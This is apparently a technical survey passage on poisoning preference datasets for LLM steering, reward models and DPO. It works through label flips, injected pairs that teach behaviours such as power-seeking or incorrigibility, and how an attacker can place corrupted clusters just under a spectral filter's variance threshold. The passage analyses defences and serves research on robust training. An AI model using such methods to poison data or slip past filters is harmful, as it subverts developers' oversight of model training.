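# Inlier and Outlier Poisoning of Preference Datasets

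## Preference pairs, learned directions and two kinds of corruption

A preference dataset is a collection of comparisons that developers use to shape a large language model's behavior. Each entry, called a preference pair, contains a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that marks one response as preferred or as showing some trait. A training method uses many such pairs to extract a learned direction, a vector that points from the unwanted responses towards the wanted ones. Corrupt pairs can turn or shorten this vector. Researchers call this poisoning, whether an attacker or a software bug causes it. The poisoning rate (ε) is the fraction of pairs that are corrupted.

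Corrupted pairs may lie far from the clean ones (outlier corruption) or among them (inlier corruption). Outlier corruption shifts a plain average more, but inlier corruption is harder to find, so which kind does more harm depends on what checks the data went through before training.

### One pair, two routes

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al., 2023) gives a typical example. The prompt tells the model that its developers would like it to use more slang and less formal language, and asks whether it consents. Response A consents and response B refuses. The trait is corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people change it, so A is the positive response and B is the negative one.

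The first route goes through the model's activations. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents every token (a word or part of a word) by a long list of numbers, the token's activation. Panickssery and colleagues ran the model on the question once with the letter A appended and once with the letter B, and recorded the activation of that letter at one chosen layer. They repeated this over a whole dataset of questions and averaged the differences:

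v = (1/N) Σ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

Here N is the number of pairs, xᵢ is a prompt, yᵢ⁺ and yᵢ⁻ are its positive and negative responses, and a is the activation. The steering vector v is the mean activation of the positive responses minus the mean activation of the negative ones. Both responses in a pair share the same prompt, so most of the prompt's contribution cancels out.

The researchers steered the model by adding a multiple of v to the activations at every position after the prompt, without changing the model's weights. They built a vector for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and tested it on a prompt in which a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal. The model praised the idea with a multiplier of 2 and advised against it with a multiplier of −2.

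The second route fits a model to the labels. It usually starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every response has a hidden score, its reward, and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻ | x) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The difference inside the brackets is the margin. At a margin of 0, people are equally likely to pick either response. At a margin of 2, they pick the first about 88% of the time, and at a margin of 4, about 98%. Developers train a reward model by choosing the function r that makes the recorded labels most probable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the reward model is often a language model with one linear layer on top, which turns the final activation into a single number. The weights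 of that layer form a vector w, and the margin of a pair is w multiplied by the difference between the two responses' features. This w is the learned direction of the second route. The developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model itself to produce responses that score well.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model. It defines the reward of a response as

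r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, π_ref is the probability under a fixed reference model, and β controls how closely training ties the two together. (The full derivation has one more term, which depends only on the prompt and cancels in the margin.) Putting this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that developers can minimise directly on the pairs. In the slang example, training pushes up the probability of consenting and pushes down the probability of refusing. A real network trained this way has no single vector that one could call its direction. Theorists therefore often study a simplified "log-linear" version in which it does.

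A steering vector gives every pair the same weight, 1/N, whereas DPO weights each pair in proportion to the probability that the current model assigns to the order opposite to the pair's label. If the model agrees with the label by a margin of 4, the weight is about 0.02. If it disagrees by the same margin, the weight is about 0.98, so a label that strongly contradicts what the model has learned has a large effect on training. A reward model trained on the Bradley–Terry loss weights pairs in the same way.

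### How pairs go wrong

Often the cause is a fault in how the data was generated. Software writes many of the datasets for steering, and Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, point out that this process can fail. For example, Argilla, a company that makes annotation software, sorted UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset with scores from GPT-4, by score and found responses with the top mark of 10 next to highly negative written critiques. The bug had been public for months before anyone found it. When Argilla published its notes, it had narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes a much larger effect, with the corrected ratings selecting a different preferred response in nearly half of all examples.

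People also mislabel pairs or disagree about them. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of human comparisons, researchers and annotators agreed on only 63% of choices. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored several open preference datasets with an independent reward model. In four of them (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer), the model gave the chosen response the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs. Not all of the remaining pairs are mislabeled, because the reward model also makes mistakes and some pairs contain two nearly identical responses. Still, this much ordinary disagreement makes corrupted labels harder to detect.

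Asking annotators to explain their choices may not help much in catching reversed labels. Wu had 50 people compare AI responses, and on one trial in five the next page showed the response they had rejected as the one they had picked. They failed to notice 91% of these 200 swaps, and many went on to justify a choice they had not made. The experimenter made the swaps, so the figure is not a natural error rate, but it does suggest that annotators will rarely notice if their labels are later reversed.

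Sharing datasets gives a hostile contributor a way in. Rafailov and colleagues remark that practitioners would like to reuse public preference data instead of collecting their own, and according to Djuhera and colleagues, many open models are now built on open datasets. Steering data is also shared. The page *Public LLM Datasets on Hugging Face* offers three sets of about 1,000 pairs each, for conciseness, positivity and formality. Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, warn that a user who downloads both the pairs and the finished vector can recompute the vector and confirm that it matches, but a match doesn't show that the texts haven't been poisoned. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested preference learning with 22 models in eight scenarios and found that poisoned data can plant hidden content or biases in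 models that otherwise appear to work normally.

### Injected pairs, label flips and edited texts

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that are common in the literature. In data injection, the attacker adds new pairs with their own prompts and responses. In a label flip, the attacker swaps the preferred and rejected responses of an existing pair and leaves both texts unchanged. Flips don't change the size of the dataset, and they limit the attacker to existing comparisons. Some experiments use a hybrid in which, as in Anderson and colleagues' work, pairs from outside the dataset replace clean ones and the size stays the same.

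Another way to corrupt a dataset is to edit the texts slightly and leave the labels unchanged. Aidakhmetov and colleagues altered 4–6% of the tokens in a steering dataset, under constraints meant to keep each text a plausible paraphrase of the original.

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) base a defence on an exact description of a label flip. If d is the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one, a flip turns d into −d and changes nothing else. The length of d stays the same, so a filter that uses only this length cannot detect the flip. A filter that pools all the responses and ignores the labels cannot detect it either, because the pool contains the same texts.

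### Far from what?

Government statisticians have long used "outlier" and "inlier" for positions in a distribution. Winkler's *Problems with Inliers*, written at the US Census Bureau, defines an outlier as a value in the tail of a distribution and an inlier as a value in the interior that is nevertheless wrong. His simplest example is a temperature in the wrong unit. A reading of 20 looks fine in a column of winter Fahrenheit temperatures, even if the person who entered it meant a mild 20 degrees Celsius. Eurostat's *Glossary:Outlier* (2021) has the same definition.

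Winkler's remedy is to examine the data in other ways. For example, some of his inliers become outliers when plotted against the previous year's values. The working paper *Identifying Inliers* similarly says that an inlier is practically impossible to identify from a single variable, but that its relationship to other variables can reveal it. It also says that an inlier generally does not disturb the results, while Winkler warns that enough of them can seriously affect an analysis. Both can be right, since the first claim is about one bad value and the second is about many.

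In preference data, outlier corruption consists of corrupted examples that lie far from the clean distribution in whatever representation the defender checks. Inlier corruption consists of corrupted examples that lie within the spread of the clean distribution, so no single example stands out. The choice of representation matters a great deal, and the defender has at least three options.

Wording makes some corrupted pairs easier to spot than others. In one experiment, Anderson and colleagues replaced clean responses with strings of random characters, which anyone reading the dataset would spot. The same reader could easily miss a flipped pair, because both responses are ordinary text.

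Another is activation. Flip the slang example, and the activation of the consenting answer lands among the negative responses, on the wrong side of its class. Whether it stands out there depends on how far apart the two classes lie compared with how widely each one spreads. Anderson and colleagues use a ratio of this kind to compare clean and corrupted activations:

SNR = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖ / √(Tr Σ₁ + Tr Σ₂)

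The numerator is the distance between the means of the two groups, and the denominator combines their total variances. A small value means the groups are mixed together, and a large value means they form separate clusters. The same ratio, applied to the positive and negative responses, roughly indicates how visible a flip would be.

The last is the margin, as measured by a trusted reward model. Flipping a clear pair with a margin of 4 produces a conspicuous margin of −4, but flipping a close pair with a margin of 0.2 produces −0.2, which is hard to distinguish from the margins of other close pairs. A negative margin alone is weak evidence of a flip, because the reward model of Djuhera and colleagues gave negative margins to 20–30% of the pairs in four widely used datasets.

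The same flipped pair can be an inlier in its wording, an outlier in its margin, and somewhere in between in its activations. Calling corruption "undetectable" is therefore not very informative unless we know which of these the defender measured.

### Odd examples and odd sets

A dataset can look abnormal as a whole even when no single example looks odd. Suppose a defender computes a score for each of 1,000 pairs, and clean scores have a standard deviation of 1. An attacker raises 100 of the scores by 1. None of the shifted pairs looks suspicious on its own, since about a third of clean scores lie at least that far from the mean. But the mean of the whole set rises by 0.1, while chance would move it by only about 0.03. This would give the defender good reason to worry, but only if they knew the clean mean and could compare the new one with it.

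The steering vector is a difference of averages over the preference dataset, so if the vector has moved, the dataset has changed in a measurable way. However, the defender usually has no clean copy of the dataset to measure against.

In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) use this kind of reasoning to filter datasets of images and captions. They argue that a small number of poisoned examples must reinforce one another to change what a model learns, and that this can leave traces across the corpus even when each image fits its caption. For instance, the same phrase might recur with quite different pictures. Over 19 attack configurations, their filter removed on average 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. It did worse against some attacks designed with the filter in mind, and it also removed data from corpora that contained no poison. These figures probably do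 not transfer to preference pairs, partly because a label flip adds no repeated phrase for such a filter to find.

A set can also look normal on one measure and abnormal on another. When Wu flipped 10% of the labels in a preference dataset at random, the share of pairs that a reward model ordered correctly fell by only 0.9 percentage points, a drop unlikely to prompt an audit. Wu's tests detected the corruption in the distribution of margins, but they require either several trained models or a reference known to be clean, and developers normally have neither.

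### A clash of terms

Robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay accurate despite bad data, uses "inlier" and "outlier" in a different sense, to describe where a point came from. In the standard setup, described in *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications* (2024), the inliers are n samples drawn from a clean distribution. An adversary inspects them all and replaces a fraction ε with any points it likes. The replacements count as outliers wherever they lie, even in the middle of the clean data. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, likewise describe their subject as learning in the presence of outliers.

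Anderson and colleagues follow this convention, calling all clean data "inliers" and all corrupted data "outliers". They describe mislabelled pairs as outliers that "fit the data distribution", which would make them inliers by Winkler's definition. From here on, both words refer to position, so a mislabelled pair that blends in with the clean ones is inlier corruption, even if the original study used a different term.

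## How corrupted pairs change the length and angle of the direction

A steering vector is an average of differences, one from each preference pair, so simple arithmetic gives the effect of poisoning. Suppose a dataset has N pairs, of which a fraction ε is corrupt. Let v be the average difference over the clean pairs (the clean direction) and u the average difference over the corrupted ones. The clean pairs contribute (1−ε)N·v to the total and the corrupted pairs contribute εN·u. Dividing by N gives the direction that the developer actually obtains:

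v′ = (1−ε)v + εu

This mixture is Huber's contamination model, in which each data point comes from the clean distribution with probability 1−ε and from some other distribution with probability ε. *Outlier-Resistant Estimators for Average Treatment Effect in Causal Inference* (2021) gives the same expression for the limit of a sample mean under this contamination. As Diakonikolas and Kane explain, Huber's adversary can only add points, without looking at the clean ones. If corrupted pairs replace clean pairs at random, v stays close to its value in the original dataset. An adversary who chooses which clean pairs to remove can shift v as well. Anderson and Phillips (2025) observe in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* that the resulting error is hard to avoid.

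The formula defines ε as the fraction of pairs that are corrupt, which is right only if every pair has the same weight. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi et al., 2026) averages over all the tokens in the responses, so longer responses have more weight. If 10% of the pairs are corrupt and their responses are three times as long as the others, they contain 25% of the tokens, so the effective ε is 0.25.

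The same arithmetic describes the start of DPO. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) shows that, for a log-linear model, the update from each pair follows the difference between the features of its two responses. Training begins at the reference model, where every margin is 0, so every pair has the same weight, 1/2. The first step over the whole dataset therefore follows the unweighted average of the differences, and the mixture formula gives its direction. After that step, the weights become unequal and the formula is only approximate.

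### The parts along and across

To see what u does to v, split it into a part along v and a part across it, at right angles. Take v to have length 1. If u has length ℓ and its cosine with v is c, the part along v is a = ℓc and the part across is b = ℓ√(1−c²). The poisoned direction v′ then has a component of 1−ε+εa along v and a component of εb across it, which gives

length of v′ = √[(1−ε+εa)² + (εb)²]

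tan θ = εb / (1−ε+εa)

where θ is the angle between v′ and v. (If the denominator is negative, the angle is more than 90° and v′ points away from the trait.) Only the part across v can rotate the direction. Without it, poisoning can shorten, lengthen or reverse the vector, but not tilt it.

When a developer adds v′ to a model's activations, the component of v′ along v pushes the model towards the wanted trait, and the component perpendicular to v pushes it towards something else.

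### Five cases at a poisoning rate of 30%

When both responses in each corrupted pair are random characters, nothing systematic separates the "positive" response from the "negative" one, so the differences largely cancel and u is close to zero. Flipping the labels of randomly chosen pairs reverses their differences, which gives u = −v.

If the corrupted pairs teach another behavior, u is that behavior's steering vector, and the effect on the direction depends on the cosine between u and v. Anderson and colleagues measured the cosines between steering vectors for six behaviors. The vector for coordinating with other AIs had a cosine of −0.67 with the one for incorrigibility and 0.80 with the one for power-seeking. Some vectors were nearly orthogonal, such as those for power-seeking and a preference for immediate reward, which had a cosine of −0.12.

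The table applies the formulas to these cases with ε = 0.3. In the cases where the corrupted pairs teach another behavior, u and v are set to the same length. Real vectors differ in length, so the table's values are worked examples, not measurements.

| Corrupted pairs | Length of v′ | Rotation | Distance between v′ and v | Cosine with the injected behavior, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
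| Random text (u ≈ 0) | 0.70 | 0° | 0.30 | – |
| Label flips (u = −v) | 0.40 | 0° | 0.60 | – |
| Another behavior, cosine −0.67 | 0.55 | 24° | 0.55 | −0.67 to −0.31 |
| Another behavior, cosine 0 | 0.76 | 23° | 0.42 | 0 to 0.39 |
| Another behavior, cosine 0.80 | 0.96 | 11° | 0.19 | 0.80 to 0.90 |

For example, when the cosine between u and v is −0.67, u has a component of −0.67 along v and 0.74 perpendicular to it. The components of v′ are then 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 along v and 0.3 × 0.74 = 0.22 perpendicular to it, so v′ has a length of 0.55 and is at an angle of 24° to v.

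An unrelated behavior rotates the direction by almost the same angle, but it adds a larger sideways component (0.30 instead of 0.22) and leaves more of the original direction in place (0.70 instead of 0.50). The largest rotation lies between these two cases. When u is as long as v and ε is below one half, the maximum angle satisfies sin θ = ε/(1−ε). At ε = 0.3, this angle is about 25° and occurs when the cosine between u and v is −0.43. To turn the direction further with 30% of the pairs, u has to be longer than v.

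The last column has to be read against what the clean vector already does. At −0.67, the clean vector pushes against the injected behavior, and poisoning only weakens this side effect. With an unrelated behavior, poisoning adds a push that the clean vector lacks. At 0.80, the clean vector already promotes the injected behavior strongly, and the poisoned vector promotes it slightly more.

Both zeros in the rotation column are idealized, because the differences between random texts never cancel completely. Suppose 300 of 1,000 pairs are random and each of their differences is twice as long as v. The average of these differences is about 2/√300 ≈ 0.12 times as long as v, which contributes 0.035 to v′ and tilts it by roughly 3°. A larger dataset with the same poisoning rate would reduce the tilt.

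Flipping labels rotates the vector if the average difference of the flipped pairs doesn't point along v. If it does point along v but is longer than the average for the whole dataset, the vector loses more length than the table shows. For example, suppose the average difference over the whole dataset has length 1 before any flips, and the 30% of pairs that are flipped have an average difference of length 2 in the same direction. Each flip subtracts a pair's difference twice, once by removing it and once by adding its negative, so the new average is 1 − 2 × 0.3 × 2 = −0.2, which points backwards even though 70% of the labels are correct.

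### Distance against number

Subtracting v from both sides of the mixture formula gives

v′ − v = ε(u − v)

The direction moves by the poisoning rate times the distance between the corrupted average and the clean one. In robust statistics, the shift per unit of contamination is called the influence function. For a mean, it equals this distance, and *Streaming robust covariance estimation and sequential outlier detection* (2026) notes that it has no upper bound.

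In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) use the equivalent rule for a single example to study intrusion detectors that compare new network traffic with the average of earlier traffic. Replacing one of n points moves the average by (new point − old point)/n, so the size of the shift is proportional to the distance between the two points.

An attacker can therefore rotate the direction by the same angle with fewer corrupted pairs if their differences are longer. Suppose the corrupted differences are all perpendicular to v and point the same way, and let ℓ be their length relative to v. The formula for the angle becomes tan θ = εℓ/(1−ε), so 3% of pairs with differences ten times as long as v rotate the direction by 17°. At ordinary length (ℓ = 1), the same rotation takes about 24% of the pairs, roughly eight times as many.

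A single corrupted pair can turn the direction by a large angle if its difference is long enough. Among 1,000 pairs, one difference perpendicular to v and 999 times as long would turn the direction by 45°. This illustrates Diakonikolas and Kane's point that a single outlier can arbitrarily compromise an average. But an attacker who supplies text cannot choose activations freely, and there may be no text that produces such an activation. Anderson and colleagues inserted outliers directly into activation space to rotate a vector by a chosen angle.

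If a developer averages the pairs without filtering, outlier corruption does more damage per example than corruption that resembles the clean behavior. When u and v have the same length, the distance between them is √(2−2c) times that length, where c is their cosine. This factor is 0.63 at a cosine of 0.80 and 1.83 at −0.67, so a pair for the opposed behavior moves the vector nearly three times as far as a pair for the similar one. If u equals v, the vector doesn't move, however many pairs the attacker controls. An attacker who wants to stay close to the clean behavior must therefore corrupt more pairs or accept a smaller shift.

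However, these distances are between averages, and individual pairs vary widely around those averages. Each clean difference reflects its pair's topic and wording as well as the trait. The effects of topic and wording mostly cancel in the average, so a typical clean difference can be much longer than v. Corrupted pairs with differences of the same length can then produce a long u if they all deviate in the same direction, which is one reason filters that check pairs one at a time can miss them.

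The distance the vector moves is also a poor measure of harm. Label flips move it further than anything else in the table, but it still points in the right direction.

### Why lost length can be repaired

If poisoning has reduced the vector from v to 0.4v, a developer who makes the multiplier α (the steering strength) 2.5 times as large adds exactly the same vector as before. Steering then has the same effects as it did with the clean vector, including any side effects.

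The developer can do this without knowing the poisoning rate, by trying several strengths and watching the model's behavior, as many developers already do. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analyzed how the strength α affects a simplified language model and compared their predictions with the behavior of eleven real models. As α grows, the probability of the target concept rises along an S-shaped curve. The model's prediction error (its cross-entropy on ordinary text) also rises, at first in proportion to α². They suggest finding the largest strength at which the output is still sound, then choosing the strength within that range that best expresses the concept while keeping the loss of quality under a set limit.

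If label flips had shortened the vector to 0.4 of its clean length, this procedure would lead to a larger α. At the old α, the vector would have a weaker effect, but it would add only about 0.4² = 16% as much prediction error as the clean vector, so α could be raised considerably.

Some pipelines make the correction automatically. Hiramatsu and colleagues divide the vector by its length before scaling it to a set fraction of the typical activation. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) also uses vectors of length 1 with a separate coefficient. The random text and the label flips in the table would make no difference in either pipeline.

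Other studies hold the strength fixed or vary it over a narrow range. Anderson and colleagues chose α on the clean vector and kept it for all the poisoned ones, so a poisoned vector that is shorter steers less in their results. They say that a method that could tune the length would be "almost totally immune" to label flips. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) scores vectors with multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. A vector reduced to 0.4 of its clean length could reach at most 0.6 of that length in such a test, and might seem to fail when it only needed a larger multiplier.

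Rescaling enlarges random error along with the signal. When 45% of the labels are flipped at random, only a tenth of the clean vector remains, and restoring its length also multiplies the noise in the average by ten. At 50%, none of the clean vector remains to rescale, and above 50% the vector points the opposite way. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports a related effect in uncorrupted data. Vectors from small datasets worked best at low coefficients, while those from larger datasets kept improving as the coefficient increased, probably because the small-sample vectors contained more noise.

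In a linear reward model, multiplying the weight vector w by 0.4 shrinks every margin but leaves the ranking of any two responses unchanged. Rotating w, however, can reverse rankings, starting with pairs with small margins.

### Why a rotation remains

Raising the strength α multiplies every component of the vector by the same factor. In the −0.67 case, doubling α restores the component along v from 0.50 to 1, but it also raises the component across v from 0.22 to 0.45, so the angle stays at 24°. Pipelines that normalize the vector rescale it automatically.

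The unwanted component causes side effects that grow with the coefficient α. Ong and colleagues steered three models towards about 50 behaviors each, scored the output on 67, and found that side effects grew roughly in proportion to the coefficient. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that the intended effect and the side effects generally rise together across 23 steering methods and baselines. In the analysis by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the output at very large α depends only on the vector's direction, which a rotation changes, and no longer on the prompt or the vector's length.

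In principle, one could invert the mixture formula:

v = (v′ − εu) / (1−ε)

This requires ε and u. The developer has neither and cannot calculate them from the poisoned vector v′ alone, because many combinations of v, u and ε give the same v′.

Foreign components are hard to spot in the vector because clean vectors are also mixtures. Hiramatsu and colleagues subtracted the average activation on general instructions from the average on medical research questions. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each difference from a few recurring directions. In one model, it found separate directions for cell-signaling vocabulary, treatment jargon, research findings and diseases. An injected behavior would be one more direction, and someone would have to recognize that it did not belong.

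Methods that remove a side effect generally require the developer to specify it. *OPIUM* (2026) optimizes a new vector to keep the wanted behavior while holding a second behavior at its level in the unsteered model. It takes a set of prompts for each behavior, so it can help a developer who already suspects which behavior the poisoned pairs introduced.

Even if the developer knows the injected behavior's direction, u, removing the component of v′ along u can leave the result further from the clean direction, v. If the two behaviors are unrelated, the removal leaves v at 0.70 of its length, and rescaling restores it. But if their cosine is 0.80, the removal also takes out much of v, and the angle between the result and v grows from 11° to 53°. At a cosine of −0.67, the angle grows from 24° to 42°. Ong and colleagues also cite earlier work in which making steering vectors perpendicular to one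 another did not stop the behaviors from interfering.

The effect of a rotation depends on where the new component points. In experiments by Ong and colleagues, steering along a random direction changed the judged scores by about 0.007 points on a four-point scale, while the median significant side effect of a real behavior vector was 0.20 to 0.25 points. A 17° rotation towards a random direction would therefore do little harm, since a vector restored to its full length keeps 96% of its component along v. The same rotation towards a coherent behavior could be much more noticeable. The angle is not enough to predict which behaviors will change, though, because the similarity between two steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in the side effects they measured.

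## Why distant examples can be filtered and nearby ones cannot

Distant pairs move a plain average the most, but a developer can remove them before averaging. The remaining damage depends on how far out a corrupted pair can lie before the filter removes it. In a space with thousands of dimensions, this distance can be large.

The calculation treats the difference between the two responses of each pair as a point in d-dimensional space. It assumes that the clean points follow a Gaussian distribution centered on the clean direction v, with a variance of 1 in every direction. All distances in this section are in units of that standard deviation. The corrupted points again follow Huber's contamination model, so the attacker may choose any distribution for them. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) traces this model to a 1964 paper by the statistician Peter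 Huber. The numerical examples use ε = 0.1 and d = 4,096, the length of an activation in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

### The shell at √d

In one dimension, about 95% of clean points lie within 2 standard deviations of the mean, but in 4,096 dimensions practically none do. The squared distance from the mean is a sum of d squared deviations that average 1 each, so a typical clean point lies at a distance of √d, or 64. The distances have a standard deviation of only about 0.7, so more than 99% of clean points lie between 62 and 66. The clean data therefore form a thin shell around an almost empty center.

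The simplest defence, distance pruning, removes every point beyond some cutoff. It works well against extreme outliers. If 10% of the points lay at a distance of 6,400, they would move the mean by 640, and a cutoff at 67 would remove all of them and almost no clean data. But the cutoff can't go much lower, because there are clean points just below it.

Corrupted points at a distance of 64 pass this test. If they all lie in the same direction, they shift the mean by ε√d = 6.4 standard deviations. If v has length 5 and the cluster lies at right angles to it, this shift rotates the learned direction by 52°. Clean points rarely lie more than 3 standard deviations out in any given direction, so a point 64 out in one direction is extremely abnormal, but the total distance hides this by combining all 4,096 directions into one number. Diakonikolas and Kane use such a cluster as their simplest example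 of why pruning is not enough.

In many dimensions, the usual versions of the median do no better than the mean, even though the median of a list of numbers hardly depends on how extreme the largest ones are. Suppose the cluster's displacement of 64 is spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates, so that it lies 1 above the clean mean in each. The coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each coordinate separately, moves by only 0.14 per coordinate, but its total shift is 0.14 × √4,096 ≈ 8.9. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data, moves by about 7.2 if the cluster is tight. Both shifts are larger than the mean's 6.4.

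Anderson and Phillips found the same weakness in simulations with a tight cluster at √d. Both medians did considerably worse than methods designed for such attacks, and so did a simplified version of the Lee–Valiant estimator, which drops the points farthest from a first estimate. At high poisoning rates, all three seemed to do worse than even the plain mean.

Statisticians have long known an estimator that works, the Tukey median, which stays close to the median of the data along every direction. Its error is proportional to ε and does not grow with the dimension d. But there are infinitely many directions to check, and the known exact algorithms take time exponential in d. Around 2016, two research groups independently found fast alternatives.

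### The spectral filter

*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) explains that if a small fraction of corrupted points moves the mean a long way, many of those points must lie very far out in the same direction. A defender can look for that direction without testing each point separately.

Corrupted points that don't share a direction do little harm. Suppose 80 of 800 points are corrupted and lie at a distance of 64 in random directions. Their contributions mostly cancel, so together they move the mean by about 0.7, the same amount as 80 clean points would. A defender may be unable to tell them from clean points, but doesn't need to. Diakonikolas and Kane conclude that a defender only has to find a "conspiracy" of points that shift the mean in the same direction.

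Points that pull the same way also increase the variance in that direction. The filter uses this fact, and Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, set it out as a short loop:

1. Compute the mean of the points and their covariance matrix, which contains the variance in every direction.
2. Find the direction with the largest variance (the top eigenvector of the matrix) and the variance in that direction (the top eigenvalue).
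3. If this variance is below a threshold, stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, measure how far out each point lies along this direction. Find a cutoff beyond which there are many more points than a clean distribution would put there, and remove them.
5. Go back to step 1 with the remaining points.

The extra variance is easy to calculate for a cluster at distance D from the clean mean. Suppose the cluster has the same spread as the clean data. The overall mean moves by εD towards the cluster, so the clean points are now centered εD behind it and the corrupted points (1−ε)D ahead of it. The variance in this direction rises by

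(1−ε)(εD)² + ε[(1−ε)D]² = ε(1−ε)D²

At D = 64 and ε = 0.1, the variance increases by about 369, compared with a clean variance of 1. Measured from the overall mean, the clean points lie around −6.4 and the corrupted ones around 57.6, so a cutoff between the two groups removes the whole corrupted cluster and no clean points. On the next pass, the top variance is back to normal and the filter stops.

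In the group's simulations, which had 10% corrupt points and 100 to 400 dimensions, the error of distance pruning grew with the dimension. The filter's error was almost the same as that of the mean of the clean points alone.

The filter also removes some clean data. Diakonikolas and Kane's analysis requires only that each step remove more corrupted points than clean ones on average. *Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions via ℓ₀ Minimization* (2020) describes a harder case, with two clusters at about √d, in which filtering may remove many clean points.

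Diakonikolas and colleagues added noise to the genetic records of 1,387 Europeans. Their filter removed most of the noise but also some real records, particularly those of people from Eastern Europe and Turkey. The dataset contained only four people from Turkey. If a preference dataset has only a few pairs on an unusual topic, a filter could remove them in the same way.

### What fits under the threshold

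Moving the cluster closer reduces the shift in the mean in proportion to D, but the extra variance in proportion to D². At D = 10, the cluster shifts the mean by 1 and adds a variance of 9. At D = 1, it shifts the mean by 0.1 and adds a variance of only 0.09, which is easy to miss.

If the filter tolerates an added variance of λ, the cluster can lie at any distance up to √(λ/[ε(1−ε)]). The largest shift that it can produce without triggering the filter is

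s = √(λε/(1−ε))

With λ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the cluster can lie 3.3 standard deviations out and shift the mean by 0.33. Distance pruning alone would allow a shift of 6.4, about 19 times as much.

Splitting the corrupted points among several directions does not help the attacker much. If there are two clusters at right angles, each has half as many points, so it can lie about 1.4 times as far out before the variance in its direction reaches the limit. Each cluster then shifts the mean about 0.7 times as far as the single cluster did, and the two shifts combine to roughly the original length. Diakonikolas and Kane prove more generally that, for any arrangement of the corrupted points, if no direction has a variance above 1 + λ, the mean is off by at most a constant times √(ελ), plus a small term for the natural variation of the clean data.

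A lower threshold would limit the attacker to a smaller shift in the mean, but how low the defender can set it depends on what they know about the clean data. Anderson and Phillips report that a published implementation for Gaussian data uses a threshold of 1 + 3ε log(1/ε), which is 1.69 at ε = 0.1 and allows a shift of up to 0.28. *Being Robust* also has a version for when the defender knows only that the clean data's variance is at most 1 in every direction. That version stops filtering once the largest variance in any direction falls to 9, so a single cluster can shift the mean by 0.94.

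Real activations vary more in some directions than in others. If the clean points have a standard deviation of 5 in one direction, a poisoned cluster there can lie five times as far out as in a direction with a standard deviation of 1, and produce five times the shift, for the same relative increase in variance. A defender who knows the clean covariance can rescale the data to remove this advantage, but estimating that covariance from poisoned data takes far more examples than estimating a mean. According to *Being Robust*, the number of examples needed grows roughly as d²/ε² for the covariance and d/ε² for the mean. For 4,096 dimensions and ε = 0.1, that is 1.7 billion examples for the covariance and 410,000 for the mean, before constants and logarithmic factors. Anderson and Phillips instead scaled all directions by the same factor, which corrects the overall spread but not the differences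 between directions.

### 800 examples in 4,096 dimensions

The calculations so far assume that the defender has enough data to measure the variance in every direction accurately. The simulations in *Being Robust* used 1,000 examples per dimension. At that ratio, a 4,096-dimensional activation would require about 4 million examples, but steering datasets often have around 1,000 pairs.

Suppose there are n = 800 examples. With so few points in so many dimensions, there are always directions in which the points happen to be widely spread, even if every point is clean. The largest measured variance in clean data is then close to

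(1 + √(d/n))² = (1 + 2.26)² ≈ 10.6

although the true variance is 1 in every direction. A filter with a threshold of 2 would start removing clean points. It would also have trouble stopping, because every removal reduces n and raises the largest measured variance further.

Anderson and Phillips observed this failure in simulations with 500 points in 500 dimensions, where clean data have a top variance of about 4. The plain mean of the poisoned data had an error of 2.47, and the standard filter increased it to 13.49. Raising the threshold to (1 + √(d/n) + t/√n)², with the safety margin t set to 10, reduced the error to 1.07. The mean of the clean points alone would have an error of about 1.05, so almost none of the poison's effect remained. With only 200 points, the corrected filter had an error of 1.69, compared with 17.06 for the standard one.

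These clusters were far enough out to be visible over the noise. A result from random matrix theory gives the point at which closer clusters disappear. It applies to data with the same variance in every direction except a few, called "spikes", which have extra variance. *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (2026) explains that a spike produces a top eigenvalue above the noise only if its extra variance exceeds √(d/n) times the noise variance. Below that point, the top eigenvalue settles at the edge of the noise and contains no information about the spike's size. This change is called the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché.

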